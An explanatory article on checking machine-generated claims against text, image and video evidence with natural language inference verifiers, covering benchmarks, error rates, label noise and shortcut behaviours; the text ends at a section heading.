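# Checking generated claims against video and text with natural language inference models, and where these verifiers fail

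## How a claim is checked by natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI), also known by the older name recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Given only the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", a reader would accept "There are animals outdoors", reject "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" open. These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote the examples for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

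Language models now write video captions, answers to questions and whole reports, and some of what they write is wrong. People can use NLI to check this output without reading all of it. The claim being checked serves as the hypothesis, and the evidence it should rest on serves as the premise. The evidence may be a document, an image, a sound recording or a video. A verifier is any model that takes evidence and a claim and returns either a verdict or the probability that the evidence supports the claim.

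Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic. A premise is usually said to entail a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. For example, a caption saying that dogs are running through a field entails that animals are outdoors, even though the field could be on an indoor film set. The reverse does not hold, because animals outdoors need not be dogs. This looser definition makes NLI usable on captions and news stories, where very little follows by logic alone, but it also makes the right answer depend on how much a reader may take for granted.

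### Three labels, and why "not mentioned" is the hard one

The dog sentences illustrate the three standard labels: entailment (the evidence supports the claim), contradiction (the evidence conflicts with it) and neutral (the evidence does neither). Some tests use only two labels, supported and refuted, so every neutral case has to be given one of those. The neutral label has caused most of the problems in the field's datasets.

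The first public contest for entailment systems held its workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised it as part of a series from PASCAL, a European research network (*Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, 2005). *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) describes a pilot task that asked systems to distinguish unknown cases from contradictions. In the seventh round, systems had to validate facts that other programs had extracted (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*), which is already close to checking generated claims.

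The early contests supplied fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a large neural network. SNLI, the Stanford corpus by Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs. They agreed least on neutral pairs. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

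Some of the disagreement is about whether two texts refer to the same thing. If one text reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic, they conflict only if both are about the same boat. SNLI avoids most such cases because both sentences describe a single photo. But when a verifier compares a report with an archive of news clips, the report and a clip may be about different events.

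The label a claim receives also depends on how much background knowledge annotators may use. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected 185,445 claims that annotators drew from Wikipedia and often altered, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough info. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and evidence describing her as a Colombian singer, annotators were told to answer not enough info, because a person can hold two citizenships and they should not use their own knowledge. SNLI's workers were told to use both the caption and what they knew about the world, and under that rule many people would probably call the pair a contradiction. A verifier trained on SNLI therefore learns a different boundary between labels from one trained on FEVER. When Thorne and colleagues ran a ready-made SNLI model on FEVER claims, with the correct evidence sentences supplied, it got 38.54%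 right. A model of the same design trained on FEVER got at least 80.82%, though the gap surely has other causes too.

The problems with the neutral label became more visible when images replaced text. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) created the SNLI-VE dataset by replacing each SNLI caption with the photo it described and keeping the old labels. But a photo shows more than its caption mentions, so it often confirms or contradicts a claim that the caption left open. For *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020), people relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. Only about 62% stayed neutral, while 21% became contradictions and 17% entailments. Some pairs have no clear label because they depend on an emotion in a face or on a word like "crowded". When three of the paper's authors independently labelled 100 random examples, all three agreed on 54.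 *e-ViL* (2021) describes an automatic filter for the neutral pairs, in which a text NLI model compares the claim with each of the photo's five captions. The filter discards a pair if the combined results confidently favour another label.

*VIOLIN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the first large dataset for video inference, dropped the neutral label. It pairs 15,887 subtitled clips from television series and films with 95,322 statements, half of them true. Writers made two thirds of the false statements by changing a few words in true ones. The rest are true statements about a different but similar clip. Such a statement may describe something the new clip doesn't show, without contradicting the clip, but it is still labeled false. The scores below come from models of that time.

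| Input besides the statement | Best model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54.20% | 51.38% |
| Subtitles | 66.05% | 73.85% |
| Video | 59.45% | 77.19% |
| Video and subtitles | 67.84% | 85.20% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Adding video to the subtitles raised people's accuracy by 11 points and the models' by less than 2. The human figures come from crowd workers. Liu and colleagues scored 93% when they took the test themselves.

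### From one sentence to a score

A generated sentence usually makes several claims. Suppose a captioning model writes, "A man in a blue jacket chops two onions and tips them into a hot pan." The evidence is a person's description of the same clip: "A man in a red jacket chops onions at a counter, then tips them into a frying pan." The caption as a whole is wrong, but a single verdict doesn't show how much of it is right. Checking systems therefore often split a sentence into atomic claims, each with one thing to check. Each atomic claim must make sense on its own, so "them" becomes "the onions". The verifier then compares each claim with the evidence.

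| Atomic claim | Label |
| --- | --- |
| A man chops onions. | Entailment |
| The man wears a blue jacket. | Contradiction |
| There are two onions. | Neutral |
| The man tips the onions into a pan. | Entailment |
| The pan is hot. | Neutral |

The last step is to compute the support rate, the share of claims that the verifier calls supported. Here it is two of five, or 40%. A two-label verifier that counts plausible claims as supported would report 80% for the same caption and evidence. If the verifier had the clip instead of the description, it would probably no longer label the claim about the number of onions neutral.

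When the evidence is all of Wikipedia or an hour of video, a component must first select the passages or frames to compare with the claim. FEVER's baseline system fetched the five articles nearest to the claim, kept the five sentences most similar to it, and passed those to a classifier. It labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, where guessing would give about 33%. When a supported or refuted verdict also had to come with the correct evidence, accuracy fell to 31.87%. The search had found no correct evidence in 58% of a sample of 961 failures. Such a pipeline can therefore label a true claim "unsupported" because its search failed.

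### Three kinds of verifier

The oldest kind of NLI model is a small classifier, trained on labelled pairs, that outputs a probability for each label. The first neural models for SNLI turned the premise and hypothesis separately into lists of 100 numbers and compared the lists. The best of them reached 77.6% accuracy. Later designs read the two texts together, so they can compare "blue" in the claim directly with "red" in the evidence. FEVER's classifier and many of the small models that now check text against documents work this way.

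How well such a classifier recognizes neutral cases depends on the neutral examples in its training data. FEVER has no evidence sentences for its not-enough-info claims, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some. When given the correct evidence, the classifier trained with random Wikipedia sentences reached 88.00% accuracy, against 80.82% for the one trained with sentences from the article nearest to the claim. In the full pipeline, which had to search for its evidence, training with random sentences gave only 23.53%, against 32.57% with sentences from the nearest article. Search returns on-topic sentences that neither support nor refute the claim, and the classifier trained with random sentences tended to label these as support or refutation.

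A prompted judge is a general language or vision-language model that receives the evidence, the claim and instructions in ordinary words, so it needs no labelled pairs. Its verdicts depend partly on the prompt's wording. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) gives a typical prompt, which defines each of the three labels in one line and asks for one of them without explanation. The paper tests this prompt on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model with 11 billion parameters, using a corrected version of SNLI-VE in which 35% of test pairs are entailments. With entailment listed first among the labels, the model answered entailment 57.1% of the time and was right on 44.5% of pairs. With entailment listed last, it answered entailment 82.7% of the time and was right on 41.3%.

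The same model reached 83.3% after one pass of training on the dataset. Since the network is the same, its low scores when prompted do not mean that it could not recognize what is in the photos. Neutral was still its weakest label after training, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.737, against 0.864 for entailment and 0.876 for contradiction. Llama 3.2 is small and old compared with current models, so the 41–45% does not indicate how well a leading model would do when prompted. Any judge is still worth testing for sensitivity to label order.

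The usual verifier for video is a vision-language model, prompted or trained, that takes a series of frames along with the claim. It receives nothing from between the sampled frames. VIOLIN's baselines sampled three frames a second for most of their visual features, yet with subtitles, accuracy was 67.60% using the whole clip and 66.60% using a single middle frame, so those models gained little from events that unfold over time. Developers can also have a model describe the picture, then check the claim against that description as text. Xie and colleagues tried this on photos and got 67.67%, barely more than the 66.71% of a model given only the claim. Their best model, which used the photo directly, got 71.16%.

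### What a verifier's errors do to the score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human labels. It can overstate a verifier's performance when some labels are more common than others. In the corrected test set of Do and colleagues, 20% of pairs are neutral, so a verifier that never predicted neutral could still reach 80% accuracy. Do and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, which would be at most 67% for the same verifier.

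With two labels there are two ways to go wrong. False acceptance is calling an unsupported claim supported, and false rejection is calling a supported claim unsupported. Write *a* for the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, *r* for the share of supported claims that it rejects, and *p* for the share of a system's claims that the evidence really supports. The support rate that the verifier reports is then

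*s* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*

If a verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, then *r* is 0.1, *a* is 0.2, and the formula becomes *s* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*. A captioning system with 60% of its claims supported scores 62%, which is slightly too high, and a system with 90% supported scores 83%, which is too low. The scores therefore differ by 21 points, while the real difference is 30.

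The factor of 0.7 comes from doubling the balanced accuracy (85% in this example) and subtracting one. At a balanced accuracy of 75%, the measured difference between two systems is half the real difference. At 50% it is zero, so every system gets the same score whatever it writes.

If *a* and *r* are known from a human-labelled sample, one can solve the formula for *p*, but only if the two rates hold for the system under test. Suppose a third system has 65% of its claims supported, and its false claims are crude enough that the verifier accepts only 10% of them. Its score is 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35% = 62%, the same as that of the system at 60%, so one cannot tell the two apart by score alone.

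### Supported by the evidence, or true

Even a perfect verifier would only determine whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels true and false because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st and another ranked it 42nd, so Wikipedia supports both rankings even though at most one can be right.

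Video widens this gap, because genuine footage can accompany a false claim. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) describes a clip of a real flood presented with the wrong city and year. The narration matches the pictures, but the frames cannot establish where or when the flood happened. The paper's benchmark of 195 short videos, most from Chinese platforms, therefore uses a two-layer verdict. The first layer compares the claim with descriptions of the frames and a transcript of the speech, and gives a verdict of consistent, inconsistent or unclear. The second adds web search results and gives a verdict of supported, refuted or insufficient.

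When Chen and colleagues removed the web results in one experiment, the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, found 134 of the 195 claims consistent with their videos but returned "insufficient" for 153. That is the right behaviour for a verifier that has only the clip. A system that stopped at the first layer would have passed all 134. However, the benchmark tests that layer only weakly, because annotators wrote the claims from the videos, so few cases resemble the flood. The web results may also include published fact-checks of the same claims, which would make the second layer look better than it is.

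Their proposed method gives the judge one piece of evidence at a time until the judge rates the set sufficient, and returns "insufficient" if the pool of up to ten pieces runs out first. It still marked as supported 30 of the 59 claims that people had labelled insufficient. Over the whole benchmark, it gave the wrong verdict on 89 of the 195 videos. The method marked 103 claims (52.8%) as supported, close to the 97 (49.7%) in the human labels, but only because its 37 false acceptances almost cancel its 31 false rejections.

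## Checking text against documents: small trained models and large prompted ones

Researchers have compared trained verifiers and prompted judges most thoroughly on text, where both can read the same evidence. The work started with automatic summaries of news articles, where a verifier has to flag any sentence that the article doesn't support. NLI models did badly at this, even though they had come close to human accuracy on pairs of sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites an early test in which a ready-made NLI model sorted summaries into consistent and inconsistent with 52% accuracy, barely above guessing.

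### Scoring every pair of sentences

Laban and colleagues traced the failure to length. NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, and models trained on them failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They could also fail on short texts. In one example, a four-sentence article supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. The NLI model assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment when given both texts in full.

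The repair was to split both texts into sentences and run the NLI model on every pair. For the same example it gave these probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
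| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Each summary sentence keeps its highest score, on the assumption that one supporting sentence in the article is enough. The summary's score is the average of these highest scores, which is 0.67 here and would be 0.985 without the false third sentence. A threshold chosen separately for each dataset turns the score into a verdict.

Averaging dilutes a single error, though. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would still score 0.89, so the column maxima are more useful than the final score for finding the mistake. The maximum is also sensitive to one stray high score. A second version therefore sorts all the scores in a column into 50 bins and learns from 10,000 examples how much weight to give each bin. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the simple version and 69.4% for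 the best earlier method.

Both splitting texts into sentences and training on better data improved accuracy. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a model trained on MNLI, a broader successor to SNLI, from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. A model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

Scoring sentence pairs can also fail when a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the article. Neither place entails the sentence alone, so every score in its column may be low.

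### Training a small model to combine sentences

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example of a claim that has to be checked against several sentences. A summary of an interview states that some airlines call weather and labor problems uncontrollable, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it only for labor. The verifier has to detect that the summary sentence makes four atomic claims and that the interview does not support one of them.

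Ordinary NLI data contains few such cases, so Tang and colleagues had language models write them. They began with about 400 claims from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 split each into atomic claims, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each atomic claim that support it only when taken together. For the claim that a bridge opened in 1932, the pair might be "The bridge opened in the same year as the station" and "The station dates from 1932." GPT-4 then wrote a short document that paraphrases all these sentences and supports the original claim.

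To get a document that doesn't support the claim, GPT-4 wrote another version with one of the sentences left out. The pipeline checked these versions and discarded the 53% that still supported the claim. The training data therefore pairs the same claim with a document that supports it and a very similar one that doesn't, so a model that ignored the document could not tell the two cases apart. For the other half of the synthetic data, GPT-4 summarized passages from real news articles in one sentence each. The pipeline then deleted each passage's sentences one at a time and relabelled the summary according to whether the remaining text supported it.

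This produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool earlier models. To test the result, they merged ten existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, with about 13,000 test claims. Nearly all the claims are unaltered output of summarizers, chatbots and AI search engines. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported, with partial support counting as unsupported. A verifier's score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

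| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples for the task | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the full test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| GPT-4, prompted | not public | none | 75.3% | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | not public | none | 74.1% | $165 |

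The small model therefore matched the best prompted models of early 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of GPT-4's cost. Without the 14,000 synthetic examples, the same network's score fell to 59.9%. The examples helped despite their labelling errors. When three of the authors labelled 80 of them by hand, the automatic label was right for only about four in five.

A later MiniCheck model scaled the approach up to 7 billion parameters. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* placed it first in an early version of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models, and attributed this to how the model's developers had selected the training data.

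### Wrong and doubtful labels in the benchmark

That lead depended partly on bad labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 items from LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven datasets, and from three other datasets. Four language models judged every item. When at least one disagreed with the human label, the researchers used three further prompts to check its reasoning. People then inspected the 344 items where the reasoning passed all three checks. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 items that a careful reader could label either way, and only 68 clear model errors.

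The first two groups make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered out vague claims and balanced the labels. The 16% is also a minimum for the sample, since nobody inspected the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

Of the doubtful items, 60 lacked some context (for example, the claim gives a full name where the document has only a surname), 47 depended on the meaning of words and 32 on outside knowledge. In one item, a betting company deletes an offensive tweet and explains that it was joking and meant no offense, and the claim is that the company apologized.

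Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the doubtful items, and then compared nine verifiers by macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the two labels. MiniCheck 7B dropped from second place to fifth, as OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models moved ahead of it. The cleaning may slightly favour prompted models, because people reviewed only the items where a prompted model had disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues excluded the four screening models from the ranking for this reason, but other prompted models probably disagree with similar labels.

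The wrong labels are not spread evenly. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 after cleaning, and supported ones rose from 47 to 62. In ExpertQA, which has answers to specialists' questions, unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29. Before cleaning, a verifier lost points for correctly accepting claims mislabeled as unsupported.

### Trained and prompted models since 2025

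Earlier comparisons had given the large models only an instruction. Seo and colleagues also gave them nine worked examples, and all but one of the 12 models improved. With the examples, o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best score in the study, while MiniCheck 7B scored 81.2. Part of this gain may come from the instructions, which also changed. The prompt without examples told the model to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it, whereas the prompt with examples told it to reject a claim if any of its information was missing. On the doubtful items, GPT-4o accepted 83–91% of claims in the three largest categories under the looser prompt and 57–67% under the stricter one. Anyone who prompts a judge therefore has to choose how strict it should be, and this choice affects the score.

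Training helps a small model much more than prompting does. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 67.2 with an instruction and 73.9 with the nine examples. Seo and colleagues trained the same model on ANLI and their own synthetic data, and the resulting model, ClearCheck, scored 83.8.

By November 2026, specialized verifiers no longer led the leaderboard. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top five places went to general models that answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells their own system, which combines three models and also reached 79.5%. One of the three is a general frontier model that was not trained for the task. On a sample of 2,992 claims, that model alone, prompted once per claim,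 reached 79.6% and the whole system reached 80.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A strong prompted model is now about as accurate on this benchmark as anything built for the purpose. DualFact, a video-caption checker described in a later section, also uses a text verifier without training it.

The best score has risen by only about four points since 2024, although general models have improved much more. RAGTruth, the eleventh dataset, changes the average somewhat, but bad labels probably explain much of the small gain. On ExpertQA, both GPT-4 and MiniCheck got 59% in 2024, and the leading systems of November 2026 got 59–61%. On Seo and colleagues' cleaned sample of the same dataset, models from early 2025 mostly scored between 75 and 85. The metric and the selection of claims differ, but when scores on a dataset barely change in two and a half years, bad labels are a more likely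 explanation than difficulty.

### Equal scores, different verdicts

Verifiers with nearly the same balanced accuracy often flag different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo (76.2%) with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck (77.4%) on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, which they divided into 14 sets. On 5 of these sets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. A developer who reads the flagged claims to see what a system gets wrong would therefore see different claims depending on the verifier.

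Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can also have opposite biases and report very different support rates for the same system. In the formula from the previous section, *s* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*, balanced accuracy fixes the factor in front of *p* but not the false acceptance rate *a*. Godbole and Jia found that on TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while a MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overstated it by 11.2.

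The components of Hobbs and Hinson's system show the same thing with current models. The two faster ones accept about 89% of supported claims and reject about 67% of unsupported ones. The frontier model accepts fewer supported claims (79.7%) but rejects more unsupported ones (79.5%). At a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, the factor in front of *p* is 0.59, so if two systems really differed by 10 points, even the best verifiers on this benchmark would measure a difference of about 6.

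The reliability of a single verdict depends on how many of the claims are supported. In RAGTruth, which contains answers written from supplied documents, 92% of the claims are supported. The published rates for the combined system imply that fewer than 1% of the claims it accepts in this dataset are unsupported, but that two thirds of the claims it rejects are supported. In FactCheck-GPT, which contains atomic claims from chatbot answers, only 24% of the claims are supported. A third of the claims the system accepts in that dataset are unsupported, even though it catches 89% of the unsupported ones. Verdicts are more reliable when models agree. The two faster models both accepted a claim with high confidence in 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right.

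### Where the mistakes fall

Seo and colleagues sorted the 68 clear model errors by cause. The model missed a detail of the claim in 32, misread the evidence in 25, overgeneralized in 6, and made a numerical error in 5. These errors come from prompted models on hard items, so small trained models may have a different mix.

Small and large models differ most clearly on claims that need several passages to check. Seo and colleagues added two datasets to test this: HoVer, whose claims link facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which includes tables and financial data. The scores are macro F1 after cleaning.

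| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact's sets | HoVer | CoverBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| ClearCheck 8B, direct answer | 87.1 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| o1 with nine examples | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |

ClearCheck's improvement comes mainly from training data that chains facts from different articles. A language model extracts a fact from one article, writes a question about it and answers the question from another article. The claim combines these facts, and removing one of the articles leaves it unsupported. Training on this data closed much of the gap on HoVer and about half of it on CoverBench.

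Long documents cause a related error. A model with a short input limit has to split the document into chunks, check the claim against each and keep the highest score, as SummaC does. Godbole and Jia ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on both full documents and chunks of up to 500 words. On documents longer than 500 words, it classified claims as supported 6% less often when using chunks. The drop was concentrated among claims for which no single chunk contained all the wording shared with the document. Among those claims, more than 10% switched from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% switched the other way.

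Current models can read most documents whole, but they still seem to be less accurate on longer ones. One of Hobbs and Hinson's faster models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the longer documents come from a different mix of datasets.

Splitting claims has drawbacks too. Tang and colleagues split each claim into atomic claims, usually two to four, and accepted it only if the verifier accepted them all. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points but it cost twice as much to run, and MiniCheck-FT5's score fell by 1.4 points. A likely reason is that false rejections add up. If a verifier wrongly rejects one in ten supported atomic claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject about a third of fully supported claims with four parts.

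Hobbs and Hinson's system, which also checks claims part by part, has this problem on WiCE, a set of sentences from Wikipedia. It accepts 71% of the supported claims, while one of its components, which checks each claim as a whole, accepts 88%. The same strictness helps on AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a summary of several sentences: the system catches 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the component catches 21. But Seo and colleagues found that many supported claims in this set were labelled unsupported, so some of the 12 extra catches may be errors in the labels.

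Splitting an answer into sentences can also leave pronouns with nothing to refer to. One claim in LLM-AggreFact, taken from a summary of a city council meeting, is "He supported moving cameras from current locations." Seo and colleagues had a language model discard claims that could not be checked as written, which removed about 42% of the examples. In a sample of 100 claims from RAGTruth, 85 failed the filter. The filter was deliberately strict and also removed opinions, so not all of the discarded claims had unclear pronouns.

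The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven datasets, where it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims. None of the eight verifiers they tested became more accurate on average, probably because the supplied document usually makes clear who a pronoun refers to. Rewriting should matter more when a system still has to search for its evidence, because a search for "he supported moving cameras" doesn't include the person's name.

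It is difficult to decide how closely a number in a claim must match the number in the document. In 16 of the 159 doubtful items, the doubt was over differences such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. Hobbs and Hinson added a fixed rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. On the test data it caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

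Godbole and Jia also found that verifiers tend to accept copied wording and reject paraphrase, a shortcut that belongs to the next section.

### Training a checker to name the error

A checker that only labels a long summary correct or incorrect gives an editor little help. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that goes through a text sentence by sentence, quotes the evidence for each, names the type of any error, explains it and writes a correction. To make the training data, they had language models write accurate summaries of documents and then insert one error of a chosen type, such as swapping two people, turning a forecast into a fact, reversing cause and effect, or adding a detail that the document lacks. This gave 15,660 examples. A separate test set has 519 examples that people checked by hand.

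On that test, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B identified the type of error, or the absence of one, with a balanced accuracy of 90.9%. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with one example, got 64.7%. GPT-5 got 49.1% without an example, partly because it labeled only 41% of the accurate texts error-free. Reversed links between events were the hardest errors for prompted models, and o3 found none without an example.

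The trained checker had a large advantage because the same procedure produced its training and test errors. When Bai and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, insert the errors, the checker's balanced accuracy fell to 80.7%, still far above the best prompted model's 45.3%. Its lead nearly disappeared on FRANK, a set of real summarizer errors labelled by people. Models were scored there only on whether they correctly judged if a summary contained an error. The version of the checker built on Qwen3-8B got 77.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 with one example got 77.1%, and GPT-5 got 76.5%. Detecting an error is easier than naming its type, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others, but they suggest that much of the lead was specific to inserted errors.

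Results were similar on six sets of real model output. Five came from LLM-AggreFact's original collection, and the sixth was a version of its FactCheck-GPT data. Training raised Qwen3-8B's macro F1 from 72.5 to 83.7, above MiniCheck's 81.4 but below GPT-5's 85.9. The Llama version reached only 77.5.

Writing out the analysis was essential for identifying error types. When Bai and colleagues trained the Llama version to output only the error type, its balanced accuracy on the 519 examples was 20.6%. Written reasoning may not matter for plain verdicts, since ClearCheck scored 83.8 with or without it. It still gives a person something to check, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes training a compact checker to write a few short sentences of reasoning before a one-word answer.

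The long output also reduces the savings. The Qwen version was only about five times cheaper than GPT-5 on the 519 examples ($4.40 versus $23.90), whereas MiniCheck had been over 400 times cheaper than GPT-4.

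## Shortcuts: verdicts reached without weighing the evidence

A verifier can reach the right verdict without weighing the evidence. It may infer the label from the claim's wording, accept a claim because it shares many words with the evidence, or recall the fact from training. A benchmark score counts these verdicts as correct, so a verifier that relies on such shortcuts can score well and still fail on claims where they lead to the wrong verdict.

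### Guessing from the claim alone

The claim-only test removes the evidence and measures how often a verifier still gets the label right. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on SNLI's claims without their premises. It used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it labelled 67.0% of test claims correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

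The clues come from how crowd workers wrote the claims. One premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed claim ("There are at least three people on a loading dock") replaces details with something vaguer. The neutral claim adds a purpose (she sells the sticks to provide for her family), and the contradiction contains "not". Workers used these patterns so regularly that "nobody" became a sign of contradiction and "outdoors" a sign of entailment. The instructions probably contributed, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

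Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into pairs that the claim-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The model clearly used the premise, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it did so.

SNLI-VE reuses SNLI's claims and so contains the same clues, which explains why a model given only the claim did so well there. Later sections give claim-only results for CLUE (a verifier for text, audio and video) and for video models run without their video.

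Claims written by a language model also contain these clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained only on SNLI's claims got 82% and 88% right on claims written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. More recent datasets contain weaker clues. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports claim-only accuracies of 41–58% on three Hebrew datasets, where guessing would give 33%.

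A low score from a model that sees only the claim doesn't prove that the full model uses the evidence. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI dataset, a model trained on that data scored about 43% on the two hardest rounds with the premise (the evidence text) and about 42% without it.

Large language models complicate the test because they may have learned during training whether a claim is true. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran two Llama 3.1 models with and without evidence on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. Adding evidence from an automatic search lowered their accuracy. Part of that drop may be correct behaviour, because a verifier that relies only on the abstracts it receives should answer that there is not enough information when those abstracts are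 irrelevant. The benchmark counts that answer as an error whenever the annotated evidence supports or refutes the claim. Replacing the search results with evidence selected by annotators raised accuracy by 14–22 points across models.

Even so, the most accurate of Usmanova and colleagues' nine models on ClimateCheck was a classifier that read only the claim (61.8%).

### Accepting familiar words

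McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models accept a claim because its words appear in the evidence, regardless of what the evidence means. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In every pair, the evidence contains all the words of the claim, but only half of the claims follow from it. The table shows unsupported claims that three versions of this shortcut would accept, and how often BERT, a leading model of the time, correctly rejected claims of each kind.

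| Shortcut | Evidence | Unsupported claim | BERT's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any claim made of the evidence's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| Accept any unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

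BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% there. On HANS it accepted nearly every claim, including at least 95% of the supported half.

The word-overlap rule usually works on MNLI's training data, so training did little to discourage reliance on it. The rule gives the right label for 2,158 of the examples it applies to and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the claim lacks, which a model can treat as a separate cue. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT got essentially all of HANS right, so the network could use word order once the training data required it. The improvement carried over only partly to another dataset, whose sentences compare things using the same words in a different order. There, BERT's accuracy on unsupported claims rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for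 long ones.

Relying on word overlap can still raise a model's score on recent test sets. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a rule that guessed labels using only word overlap reached an F1 score of 57% on the unfiltered dataset and 40% on the hard set kept after filtering.

The evidence is less direct for large prompted models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models, including Qwen2.5-72B reasoning step by step, tended to do worse when the claim and premise shared fewer words. These pairs also tended to be longer, so low overlap may not be the only cause. Consistent with this pattern, Godbole and Jia found that verifiers tend to accept copied wording and reject paraphrase in claims generated by language models.

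### Accepting what the model already believes

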